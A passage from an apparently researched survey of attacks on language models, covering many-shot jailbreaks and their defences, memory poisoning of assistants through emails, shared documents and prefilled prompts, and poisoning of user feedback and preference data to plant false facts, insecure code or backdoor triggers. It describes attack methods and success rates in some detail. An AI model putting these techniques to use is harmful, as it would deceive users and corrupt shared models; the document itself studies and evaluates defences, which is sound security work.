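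The last term describes *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt or the weights. The operator runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, takes the difference between its average internal activity on each set, and adds a multiple m of that difference to the model's activity as it runs. The constant a converts m into log-odds. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, so the operator can use it but a feedback attacker cannot.

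To see how the formula behaves, suppose that b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering. The probability of the unwanted behaviour is then 0.2% with no examples, 5% with nine, 50% with 36 and 95% with 81. The point at which the log-odds reach zero is

N* = (−(a × m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Steering against the behaviour with a × m = −2 would raise this point from 36 examples to 64, and steering towards the behaviour with the same strength would lower it to 16.

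Behaviour therefore changes along an S-shaped curve. The first few examples seem to have almost no effect, then the response shifts over a fairly narrow range of example counts, and further examples add little. Bigelow and colleagues call the shift sudden, though in the invented case above it takes dozens of examples and looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic scale. Either way, an operator who tries five examples and sees no effect has learned very little about what 50 would do.

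Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their reward model responded roughly in proportion to the share of hostile labels in its examples. But they varied that share within a fixed number of examples, and they had trained the model to reflect it. Bigelow and colleagues used ordinary chat models and varied the number of examples, all of which pointed the same way.

Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist. The model answered yes or no to statements that such a person might endorse, after up to 128 examples and with various amounts of steering. The team fitted the constants a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 on average for probabilities and 0.97 for switching points.

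Those fits are very good, but the held-out data covered only steering strengths that the fitting had skipped, not new personas or models. To predict a model's switching point for a given behaviour, an operator would first have to measure how that model responds to examples of it. A yes-or-no answer is also easier to predict than whether a model will write several paragraphs of dangerous instructions.

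The theory leaves several things unexplained. Bayes' rule alone does not explain why later examples should count for less, and Bigelow and colleagues took that part of the formula from earlier observations of power laws. Steering usually worked in only one or a few of the model's layers, became unpredictable when too strong, and had no clear effect on some models, including Phi-4-mini. The formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses, and it covers only binary concepts, such as having or lacking a persona. It also counts examples without regard to their order, which experiments on defences suggest matters a great deal.

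Even so, the theory helps explain what happened when Anthropic's researchers tried more training. If safety training only makes b more negative, it delays the switch. In the invented case, changing b from −6 to −12 moves the switching point from 36 examples to 144, and no finite value of b removes it. To stop the attack however many examples the prompt contains, training would have to make the model stop treating examples of harmful behaviour as evidence, while still treating all other examples as evidence.

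### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, report that training can do roughly this. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attack prompts followed by a proper response. Others were everyday conversations and number puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's conversational behavior and its ability to learn from a prompt.

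They combined the training with *input sanitisation*. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can delete these markers from user input, so that an invented conversation looks less like a real one. Attackers may then make up substitute markers, so half of the attack prompts in the training data contained some.

The team then attacked each version of the model with as many examples as would reliably fit, which was 28 for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the other tests. Another language model judged whether the responses were appropriate.

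| Test | Original model | With sanitisation | With fine-tuning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insulting the user | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope in all four tests, and in three of them extra examples stopped helping the attacker at all. This contradicts Anil and colleagues, who found that training did not change the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute markers in their training data. Without those markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that some sanitised attacks failed on their small model only because it could not interpret unfamiliar markers. If so, sanitisation would protect a larger model less.

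The two studies also differ in whether they tested attacks longer than those used in training. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts of up to ten shots and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts of up to 65 shots and tested with no more than 48. Their model may have learned to resist only attacks of familiar lengths, so the flat slopes provide little evidence of how it would respond to 500 examples.

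On the first set of harmful requests, the slope stayed negative even after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. This reassured them because they put the model's limit at 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among models that accept up to 128,000 tokens, which would be more than enough for the attack.

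Fine-tuning had mild side effects. The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as the original did, refused fewer harmless requests and scored about the same on a standard test of conversation. But in long everyday conversations, a judge preferred the original model's responses in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style and expect that more varied training data would reduce it.

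### Adding text to the prompt

An operator can also add text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such additions against a 205-shot attack that succeeded 61% of the time on requests about deception. Examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%. A written warning about jailbreaks, placed both before and after the user's text, reduced it to 2%. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected ordinary users. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that it had already put some mitigations in place, and that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better than training.

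It is tempting to conclude that warnings work and examples do not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, show that position may matter more. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example, a harmful request followed by a refusal. Without it, a many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5% of the time on HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. With the refusal at the start of the prompt, the rate was 58.0%. In the middle of the attacker's examples, the same refusal brought it down to 42.5%, and after the final request it brought it down to 4.2%. (The paper gives the undefended figure for 32 shots in one place and for 64 in another.)

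The belief formula explains why refusals at the start had little effect here and in the tests by Anil and colleagues, since a few refusals should count for little against dozens or hundreds of examples of compliance. But it cannot explain why SafeEnd's single refusal almost eliminates the attack when it comes last, because the refusal's position doesn't change the total amount of evidence.

Chen and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the same harmful request after one, two, four, eight and 16 hostile examples. The activity moved step by step away from the region typical of harmful requests and towards the one typical of harmless requests. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive that N examples in a prompt act like a small round of training on those examples, whose effect disappears when the conversation ends. The added refusal would then act like a training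 step in the opposite direction. They argue that it outweighs many hostile steps because safety training has concentrated refusals into a small region, so a single refusal pulls the model strongly towards that region.

The drift is a useful observation, but the explanation of the defence has a gap. Models of this type read from left to right, so text that comes after a request can affect only what the model writes next, not how it has already represented the request. A simpler account is that the model gives most weight to whatever it read last, and SafeEnd ensures that this is a refusal. That would also fit the success of the warning that Anil and colleagues placed at both ends of the prompt.

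The defence added about 0.05 seconds to a response, needed no retraining and hardly changed scores on tests of general ability. The share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. One of the training-based defences in the study raised the rate on the first test to 28%. The protection held as the attack grew to 256 shots. The main experiments do not include an attacker who knows about the refusal and designs a prompt to counter it, which is the most important test for a fixed and published defence.

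Operators should also be careful about adding their own examples to a prompt that already works. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of safety instruction. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt tells it that its job is to give safe responses. The researchers added either three harmless exchanges or three refusals to each kind of prompt, then tried six well-known jailbreaks that did not rely on examples.

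On AdvBench, adding the examples to a role prompt raised the share of safe responses by as much as 4.5 percentage points, while adding them to a task prompt lowered it by as much as 21.2 points. The largest drop was in Qwen-7B-Chat, which went from 96.5% safe responses to 75.3% after three harmless questions and answers were added. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task, and they recommend adding them only to role prompts.

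Their data supports the warning better than the recommendation. Averaged over all four test sets, adding examples lowered safety slightly even with role prompts, by 0.6 points when the examples were harmless exchanges and 0.9 when they were refusals. With task prompts, the average losses were 3.0 and 4.0 points. The effects varied widely between models and test sets.

The worst results with role prompts came from Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Adding three example refusals to the prompt lowered its safety on AdvBench from 90.8% to 77.6%. This is only one small model, but it shows that even examples of good behaviour can make a model less safe. SafeEnd did not have this problem in its own tests, possibly because of where it places the refusal, but nobody has compared the two placements on the same reasoning model.

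### Where newer models stand

Many-shot attacks work less well on large commercial models than they did in 2024. In experiments by Chen and colleagues using HarmBench, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, and adding the refusal reduced these rates to 4.5% and 4.2%. With 256 shots, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

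Success against Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 still rose with the number of shots, as it would if training had only raised the intercept, so these figures do not show that developers have flattened the slope. It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from the models, because commercial services often run separate safety filters. Kim and colleagues left most commercial services out of their study for that reason. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their results are weak evidence about the models that people use at the end of 2026.

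A model that rarely fails against this one attack can still be seriously vulnerable to others. In the same experiments, attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded between 36% and 100% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues recorded no successes for those attacks when the single refusal was in place.

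## False or hostile content in an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep a *memory*, a store of notes that later conversations can draw on. A false or hostile note can affect answers for weeks, whereas hostile examples in a prompt lose their effect when the conversation ends. Security researchers call deliberately planting such notes *memory poisoning*.

### How an entry reaches a later conversation

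Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the memory cycle with two formulas:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the assistant's memory before a conversation, and U is everything the user submits, including any attached document. The writing step W adds entries to M to produce M′. In a later conversation, the user submits U′, the retrieval step R picks out entries from M′, and the language model G writes the answer y from U′ and those entries.

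The second formula does not include the original document. Once W has accepted an entry, it will reach the model whenever R selects it, even if the document is gone. By then the entry usually looks like a note about the user, such as "the user prefers Brand X drinks", rather than something a stranger wrote.

Products handle these steps differently. In ChatGPT the model selects what to save, while Mem0 uses a separate program that extracts notes from the conversation. Some systems store the exact wording and others store a summary. For retrieval, some put every entry in the prompt, some select the entries closest in meaning to the request, and some use a second model to choose. A planted entry has to be written, retrieved and used, so an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each step succeeds about 73% of the time overall.

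### True memories that make unsafe requests look reasonable

Memory can make an assistant less safe even when every entry is true. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to five language models with and without memories of the user. The memories came from ten fictional people's conversations about things like work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems each supplied three entries per request, and an automatic judge counted the unsafe answers.

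| Model | Unsafe answers without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The increases range from 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the baseline without memory. Guo and colleagues call the cause *intent legitimation*, meaning that the memories make the request seem to have an innocent reason. In one example, an assistant whose memory included the user's hiking treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

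When the team added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or illness, unsafe answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme and stayed level or fell for others. This fits intent legitimation better than the simpler explanation that any extra text in the prompt weakens safety training. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the model's internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones, much as hostile examples did in the many-shot experiments.

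The histories in this study were harmless, but a feedback attacker could build one on purpose by chatting about an illness for a few days before asking for something dangerous. Guo and colleagues did not test this as an attack, but they did reword the harmful requests to suit each fictional person. The rewording made little difference without memory but sharply raised the rate of unsafe answers with it.

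Their proposed remedy looks for retrieved memories that might make a request seem legitimate, then adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests. On GPT-4o-mini, it reduced unsafe answers by about 27% on average across three memory systems. With two of them, the rate fell from about 29% to below 20%, lower than the 23.1% without any memory, so the reminder seems to make the model more cautious in general as well as cancelling the effect of the memories. With the third, A-Mem, the rate only fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, and the assistant's score on a test of remembering past conversations dropped from 30.0 to 24.4. Memory had affected GPT-4o-mini the least of the models tested, so the reminder may not work as well on a model like DeepSeek-V3.2.

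### Planting a false memory

An outsider can plant an entry without using the victim's assistant. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack called GhostWriter, in which the attacker only sends an email or calendar invitation to someone whose assistant reads their inbox. In one example, the attacker writes that a colleague has a new email address. The assistant saves it, and when the user later asks the assistant to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

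Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four fairly small or cheap models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The assistants stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate of changed behaviour was 28%, for Llama 3.1 8B with ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks and treats them as examples rather than facts.

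Existing filters look for *prompt injection*, which is text in a message or document that a model mistakes for an instruction. One such filter caught none of the GhostWriter messages. ChatGPT, when asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of the messages phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. A false email address looks just like a real one, so there is little in the text for a filter to detect.

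Pulipaka and colleagues tested larger models with an attacker who controls only a document the user shares with the assistant. Some planted entries were false preferences or beliefs, and others were rules meant to change what the assistant does, such as where it uploads files. The table gives the results when the model managed its own memory. The last two columns cover later requests on a related subject and count only cases where the entry was in the prompt.

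| Model | False preferences stored | False rules stored | Preferences that changed behaviour | Rules that changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

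When a second model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the planted entry for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded on 41% to 74% of related requests for preferences and 3% to 66% for rules.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false content mainly when writing to memory, but once a false rule was in its prompt, it followed the rule 60% of the time. The surrounding software also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false entries when the researchers gave it a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

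Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often an attack would work.

Testing an assistant one conversation at a time can miss attacks that use content planted earlier. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools) remained vulnerable to such content even when they resisted attacks within a single interaction. Content planted in reusable skills, which an agent saves for later tasks, was more effective overall than content planted in memory.

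*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message and no access to the memory store, but the attacker must know every weight of the language model. The attacker writes ordinary text on a chosen topic, so that the assistant retrieves the message when later asked about that topic, and adds a string calculated from the weights to force a particular answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the whole attack worked 35.6% of the time on the memory system MemoryOS and 18.1% of the time on another, MemGPT.

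Retrieval was the weaker step on MemoryOS. The system retrieved the planted entry for 61% of first questions on the topic, but for only 35% of the first 50 questions, as ordinary memories accumulated. When it retrieved the entry, the attack worked 77% of the time. A string calculated for one size of Qwen2.5 failed completely on two other sizes, but calculating it on two sizes at once raised the success rate to 37% and 64% on sizes not used in the calculation. GhostWriter doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it is the more realistic threat to commercial models, while InjecMEM is more relevant to companies that run open models.

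Tian and colleagues point out that the hostile message could also arrive through a compromised tool, such as an email reader. Repairing the tool would not remove the entry it had already delivered.

### Companies planting recommendations

Some businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to influence assistants' memories. Clicking one of these links, such as a "Summarize with AI" button, opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses. Free software makes such buttons easy to add to a website.

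Microsoft observed attempts in actual use, but it doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Separately, it demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which an assistant then listed among its memories as a trusted source. Microsoft's most alarming example is a hypothetical finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

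### Memory that many users share

When users share a memory, a false entry can affect all of them rather than just one account. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) studies a health-record assistant whose memory all the doctors and nurses share, because one person's queries are often useful to another. The attacker plants an entry that swaps two patients' identification numbers, so a colleague who later asks about one patient may get the other's records.

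The method comes from MINJA, an attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). MINJA needs only ordinary queries, so anyone who uses it is a feedback attacker in the strict sense. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, it planted entries more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time, though under idealised conditions.

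Operators can also share memory between users by accident. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a pooled store returned one user's entries to another. Using separate stores or checking who owned each entry prevented this. Separation doesn't help the hospital, though, because it wants its staff to share what the assistant has learned.

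The benefits of sharing can be large. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system made by the company they work for. They gave agents 97 banking tasks, four times each, without changing the models' weights. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule into memory. In one version of the experiment, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

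| Model | No memory | Learning from verdicts | Learning from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These are average success rates over the four attempts. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. The rules also helped other models. Mistral Large reached 28.9% when it read the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built. Because the tasks repeated, the experiment measures learning about recurring situations, not new ones.

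The feedback came from an automatic checker that was never wrong. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be late, missing or mistaken, but they call such noise "outside this paper's scope" and leave it for other features of their product to handle, such as ranking entries by trust. The results therefore do not show how much harm a false correction would do.

The design suggests that such harm could last, because agents have instructions never to contradict or weaken a rule labelled as verified. A false correction that the system accepted as genuine would get the same protection. False verdicts would be less powerful than false corrections. An agent that learns only from verdicts may record what to avoid after a failure but not what to do instead, so a false "wrong" could discourage a good action without teaching a specific bad one. A false "right" would be worse, because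 the agent would save the bad action as a success.

Even a small amount of bad feedback may cause trouble. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes research in which biased evaluations in a shared memory influenced later agents, and no level of contamination was safe.

### Defences

The most direct defence is to record where each memory entry came from, but summarising makes this harder. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a system that condenses a web page into a short note can drop the source and the suspicious wording while keeping the part that triggers a harmful action. The paper proposes storing the source with every entry and limiting which actions entries from untrusted sources can authorise.

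*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) makes a related proposal to set an entry's trust score to the lower of its source and content scores. A confident, well-written note that scores 0.9 for content but 0.2 for source would get 0.2. In the paper's tests, attackers could manipulate scores based on content alone, while scores that accounted for the source resisted poisoning.

Another common proposal is to store facts but not instructions. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, combines this idea with a check on the source. In its middle setting, a language model scores each new entry for its type, t, which is highest for instructions, and for its origin, o, which is highest for the user's own statements. The system calculates

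V = t × (1 − o)

and rejects the entry if V is 0.6 or more. It also rejects entries that seem unreliable or of little use. The suggested scores give these values of V:

| Type of entry | Internal email (o = 0.8) | Client email (o = 0.5) | Untrusted email (o = 0.2) | Unknown origin (o = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (t = 1.0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Workflow (t = 0.7) | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
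| Contact details (t = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact (t = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 16 combinations reach 0.6. A colleague's false address, sent from an untrusted account, scores 0.08 and passes. This may help explain why the middle setting still admitted 70% to 84% of hostile entries with Gemini-2.5-Flash. A prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button could score even lower, because it reaches the assistant as the user's own message. If the system recorded it that way, o would be 1 and V would be zero, regardless of what the prompt asked for.

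AM-Sentry's strictest setting checks seven properties, including whether an entry could change the assistant's behaviour or contradicts other memories. It reduced the share of hostile entries stored to 15% on average for three of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Adding a check at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama. The defence reduced ordinary performance only slightly. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

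Pulipaka and colleagues wrote instructions telling the assistant not to form memories from outside content, then improved them with an automatic method. With these instructions, Kimi K2.6 stored 6.2% of false preferences, but 64.6% when the attacker could adapt to the defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none in either case. Simpler instructions combined with markers around outside content kept Kimi K2.6 below 4% even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 56%.

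Users can also review what the assistant has stored. Microsoft advises them to delete entries they don't recognise and to clear the memory from time to time. According to TechRadar, the security company Forcepoint proposes holding any entry that contradicts an existing one until the user confirms it. Neither source reports testing how well people spot false entries. An obvious advertisement should be easy to notice, but the health-record study describes its planted entry as "short, plausible, and hard to audit".

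There is even less evidence on expiry. The closest thing to a test is the health-record study's defence, which includes trust scores that fall as entries age. Expiry would limit how long a false entry lasts, but it would also delete useful memories and would not stop an entry that takes effect the next day. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes simulations in which assistants mentioned stored personal details and the users' replies reinforced them. If each mention restarted the expiry period, an entry might never expire.

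## How a few accounts' ratings change a shared model

A false note in an assistant's memory usually affects one account, but a false rating can affect every user if the provider trains its model on ratings. Hillel and colleagues note that providers sometimes do this, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested whether an attacker could use feedback to make a model give other users false facts, fake financial news and insecure code.

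### An animal that does not exist

One test used the wag, an invented animal. The attacker asks the model to toss an imaginary coin and say that wags live in the African jungle if it lands heads, or that no such species is known if it lands tails. Whenever the model gives the false answer, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the ordinary question "What is a wag?", which ties the false answer to words that other people might use.

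To simulate the retraining, the researchers built a set of 2,000 rated responses. A tenth represented the attacker's ratings, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on this set with KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Then they asked the model, without the coin toss, to choose between a true and a false statement about wags.

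| What the attacker's share of the data contained | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Coin-toss prompts | 51% |
| Coin-toss prompts ending with the question | 65% |
| The plain question with the false answer | 97% |

A feedback attacker could not produce the data in the last row, because the model would almost never give the false answer to the plain question. The researchers inserted this data themselves to find the upper limit. The model scored around 60% on a short test of general knowledge, compared with 63% before training, so a provider that checked only general ability would probably have missed the change. KTO's penalty for drifting from the reference model did not prevent the change, for reasons a later section covers.

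The test offered only two answers, so a model with no belief about wags would pick the false one half the time. The 51% therefore shows only that the attack removed a correct belief. The 65% is better evidence that the attack also put a false one in its place.

### Why the model has to be unsure

Tay's users had a simpler method, telling the bot to repeat what they said. That would be nearly useless here, because a thumbs-up trains the model to make a response more probable for that prompt, and a sentence the model is told to repeat is already almost certain. With the plain question, the answer the attacker wants is unlikely to appear, and the attacker can only rate answers the model gives.

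A simplified case puts numbers on this. Suppose the model gives the false sentence with probability p and the true one otherwise. A thumbs-up on the false sentence raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, but the attacker gets the chance to give one in only a share p of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

p × (1 − p).

This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is either 1% or 99%, so one attempt when p is one half has about the same effect as 25 attempts at either extreme. A thumbs-down on the true sentence pushes in the same direction and follows the same formula, and the simulated attacker used both kinds of rating.

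Models follow the coin-toss instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model like Zephyr, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text around it. GPT-5 was used only in this check, so its result shows that a strong model will follow the instruction, but not that retraining would change the model.

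The need for an uncertain answer explains the choice of a coin-toss prompt better than another reason Hillel and colleagues give, which is that they want the score KTO uses, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), to start near zero. Training normally begins with a copy of the reference model, so this score starts at zero for every response to every prompt.

The rule that only the model can write responses is a weak protection, because the attacker's prompt contains both sentences in full and the model only chooses between them. The attacker cannot control whether the preference will carry over from a strange game to an ordinary question. Adding the question to the prompt seems to help it carry over, given the rise from 51% to 65%.

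### Fake news and insecure code

The team repeated the experiment with invented financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before training, Zephyr chose the false story 34% of the time, because small models often guess. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them hostile, the rate rose to 81%.

The researchers then varied the amounts of hostile and ordinary feedback separately. With 100 hostile items and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. Ten accounts could supply the 100 hostile items by giving ten ratings each.

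Those 100 items raised the model's acceptance rate by 39 percentage points, from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues call their result conservative because the starting rate was high. But the high starting rate could also have made the attack easier, since a model that already accepts a third of such stories has little firm knowledge for an attacker to overcome.

For the insecure code, the attacker upvoted programs that fetch data from a website without checking the site's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. Such a program runs normally, so its user may never notice the flaw. After training on 2,000 items, 200 of them hostile, the model preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-way choices and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests.

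That 60% is the most worrying number in the study because it measures what the model writes when someone simply asks for code. But the team tested only one flaw, and their example attack prompt and example test question both request data from the same cryptocurrency exchange, so the results don't show how far the effect would extend to other kinds of code.

### False facts rarely reached open answers

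False facts were much harder to plant in answers to open questions. The team tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 items, with the attacker supplying 10% to 40% of them. When asked about wags or the financial news, the model answered as it had before training. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them from the attacker, it gave false answers 16% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overwriting its knowledge, and Zephyr had presumably seen plenty of insecure code. They expect that enough hostile feedback would eventually make attacks on facts just as effective. That may be true, but an attack with 5,000 hostile ratings, half of all feedback, involves more than a few accounts.

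The multiple-choice and open-ended results also come from differently trained models. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained on the data three times, because the model might otherwise have collapsed under KTO. A provider would also need to prevent this, so the open-ended results are probably closer to what users would see.

Results with DPO, which trains on pairs of responses, were weaker still. With the same prompts and 10% of the pairs poisoned, the model chose the false claim about wags 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open answers. It is unclear from the paper whether the 11% is a total or an increase. Hillel and colleagues call these effects "comparable" to KTO's, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 65%. This gap suggests that the attack depends heavily on the training method.

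*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap between what a model chooses and what it writes. There, 10% of the DPO pairs taught a model to criticise AI whenever a prompt touched on certain subjects. The model learned to rate the attacker's preferred responses above the alternatives, but this preference carried over only partly to what it wrote. One likely reason is that DPO rewards a wider gap between two responses, and a model can widen it by making the rejected response less probable without making the preferred one likely.

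All of this was simulated. A script assembled the attacker's ratings, and each model had one round of training, which took less than an hour on one chip. The models had seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. Commercial providers may also have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. The team reported the attack to several large providers, but nobody has published a test on a live product.

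### Attackers who could write or relabel the data

Earlier researchers gave the attacker more power and still found some kinds of training hard to corrupt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. The annotator wants to create a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the word get harmful answers from the finished model.

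Poisoning 212 of about 42,500 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Its accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 73% to 43% when the secret word was present. Without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Getting the backdoor into the language model, which RLHF usually trains with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), was harder. A corrupted reward model can reward a harmful response only if the language model produces one, the same obstacle that the coin toss gets around. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or 3% if the attack covered a single topic.

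DPO may give less protection than PPO because it skips the reward model. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that an attack on DPO can succeed by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while an attack on PPO needs at least 4%. Most of that difference comes from what the attacker knows. Their attacker first trained a model on the clean data, used it to find the most influential comparisons, and flipped the labels on those.

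When they instead poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons at random, it had almost no effect, even after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's responses at 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.4 when they selected which comparisons to poison. Random poisoning needed 4% to 5% of the data to work on DPO, about as much as on PPO. Rando and Tramèr had also let their attacker pick the most harmful comparisons, but this did not make poisoning PPO more efficient.

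An ordinary user can't select comparisons in this way, because doing so requires the training data and a copy of the model. Choosing them with a different model works only sometimes. 22% of the most influential comparisons were the same for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, while Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either.

The 0.5% attack also needed a secret trigger in the prompt. Without one, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data, even when they carefully selected which data to poison, and they consider that much poisoning impractical. The wag has the same advantage as a trigger, since no honest rating involves it.

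An attacker who can write the responses doesn't need a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen subject (such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees) favourably or unfavourably. They used another language model to insert these mentions into good responses, then added the altered responses to two public preference datasets, where they made up 1% to 5% of the data.

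On one dataset, a reward model trained on clean data scored responses with favourable mentions above the originals 31% of the time. One trained on poisoned data did so 95% of the time, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The researchers then had a language model write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the ones the poisoned reward model scored highest. In most of their experiments, one round of this process at least doubled how often the language model produced the mentions the attacker wanted.

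The other dataset came from votes on Reddit, where anyone can open an account. The study shows that ordinary user feedback can reach a model's training even when the provider has no rating button, though it did not test fake votes.

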